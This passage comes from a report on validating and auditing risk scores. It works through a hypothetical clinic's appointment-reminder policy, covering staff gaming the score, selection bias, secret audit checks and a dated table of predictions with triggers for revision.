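Workshop participants did not settle how often to update a model or how to combine models that disagree, though they generally agreed that important new evidence should prompt an update, rather than a schedule alone. The hardest unresolved question is which standard of validation is both achievable and sufficient, because nobody can show that a model of catastrophic risk is accurate without outcomes to compare it with, and the model is meant to help prevent those outcomes.

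### When people's success depends on the score

A score that passed its tests can become less accurate once managers reward staff for lowering it. Suppose receptionists start cancelling appointments that patients haven't confirmed by the day before. The recorded rate of missed appointments under phone calls might fall from 4% to 2%. That would remove two illnesses from the original score and lower it by 0.36 points, even though the same patients would go without treatment.

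Choosing the policy with the lowest score can also make that score misleading, even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose a manager drafts 20 equally harmful policies, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The policy with the lowest score will look better than it is by about 0.56 points on average, twice the original margin between A and B. The clinic should therefore score the chosen policy again with fresh estimates, preferably from a different estimator, since the same one may repeat its error.

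Calibration results from before staff had an incentive to keep the score low no longer show that the inputs are accurate, so the clinic should repeat its checks whenever that incentive changes. It should also keep some checks secret. An auditor could phone a random 5% of patients with cancelled appointments, without telling staff which ones. If 200 of the cancellations were really missed appointments, about ten would be in the sample. The clinic can also keep its placebo decisions and the wording of its consistency questions private, and replace them once staff or the system's developer have seen them.

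The formula, the weights and the permitted uses should stay public, because patients need to see them in order to object. The auditor should be independent. Participants at the 2026 workshop warned against letting an organisation audit a model developer it had previously provided services to. Seven of the 12 AI companies assessed by Stelling and colleagues scored zero on involving internal auditors.

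### A dated plan for the missing outcomes

Suppose the managers follow the doctors and adopt phone calls from 1 March 2027, but keep a random 5% of patients on text messages. The other 9,500 patients all have an appointment in March. The clinic registers its predictions and the statement of permitted uses by 28 February. It calculates the triggers using its original weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Date | Outcome under phone calls | Prediction | Trigger for revision |
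|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2027 | Missed appointments | 380 (4.0%) | More than 4.4% |
| 15 April 2027 | Lost time, in a survey of 1,000 patients | 80% | More than 83% |
| 30 September 2027 | Delayed treatment after a missed appointment | 19 | Fewer than 11 or more than 28 |
| 31 March 2028 | Worsened illness | 22 | Fewer than 13 or more than 32 |

The first two triggers are the points at which A becomes the better policy if everything else is right. The clinic has too few cases to locate that point for the last two, so those triggers are results that would rarely occur by chance if the predictions were correct. A count of 22 illnesses would support the prediction for phone calls, but it would not show that calls work better than texts, because the group still receiving texts is too small for a comparison.

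A new version of the AI system, a change in the booking rules or a new trial of delayed treatment should also prompt a review of the assumptions it affects, whenever it happens. Murray and colleagues similarly say that if a model of AI risk predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures show no effect, the model's developers should re-examine the estimates. They also warn that AI abilities and attack statistics change at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what caused a trend. The clinic's random group reduces this problem for missed appointments, because any other change at the clinic should affect both groups.

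The statement should name the person who acts on a trigger and the use of the score that the trigger suspends. If more than 4.4% of patients miss their appointments, for example, staff stop saying phone calls do less harm, but both policies still go to the board. The clinic can then revise its later predictions, but it should keep the original ones and score both sets, so the record shows how accurate the system was before anyone corrected it. If nobody has scored the illnesses by 30 April 2028, permission to use the score to choose between policies should lapse.
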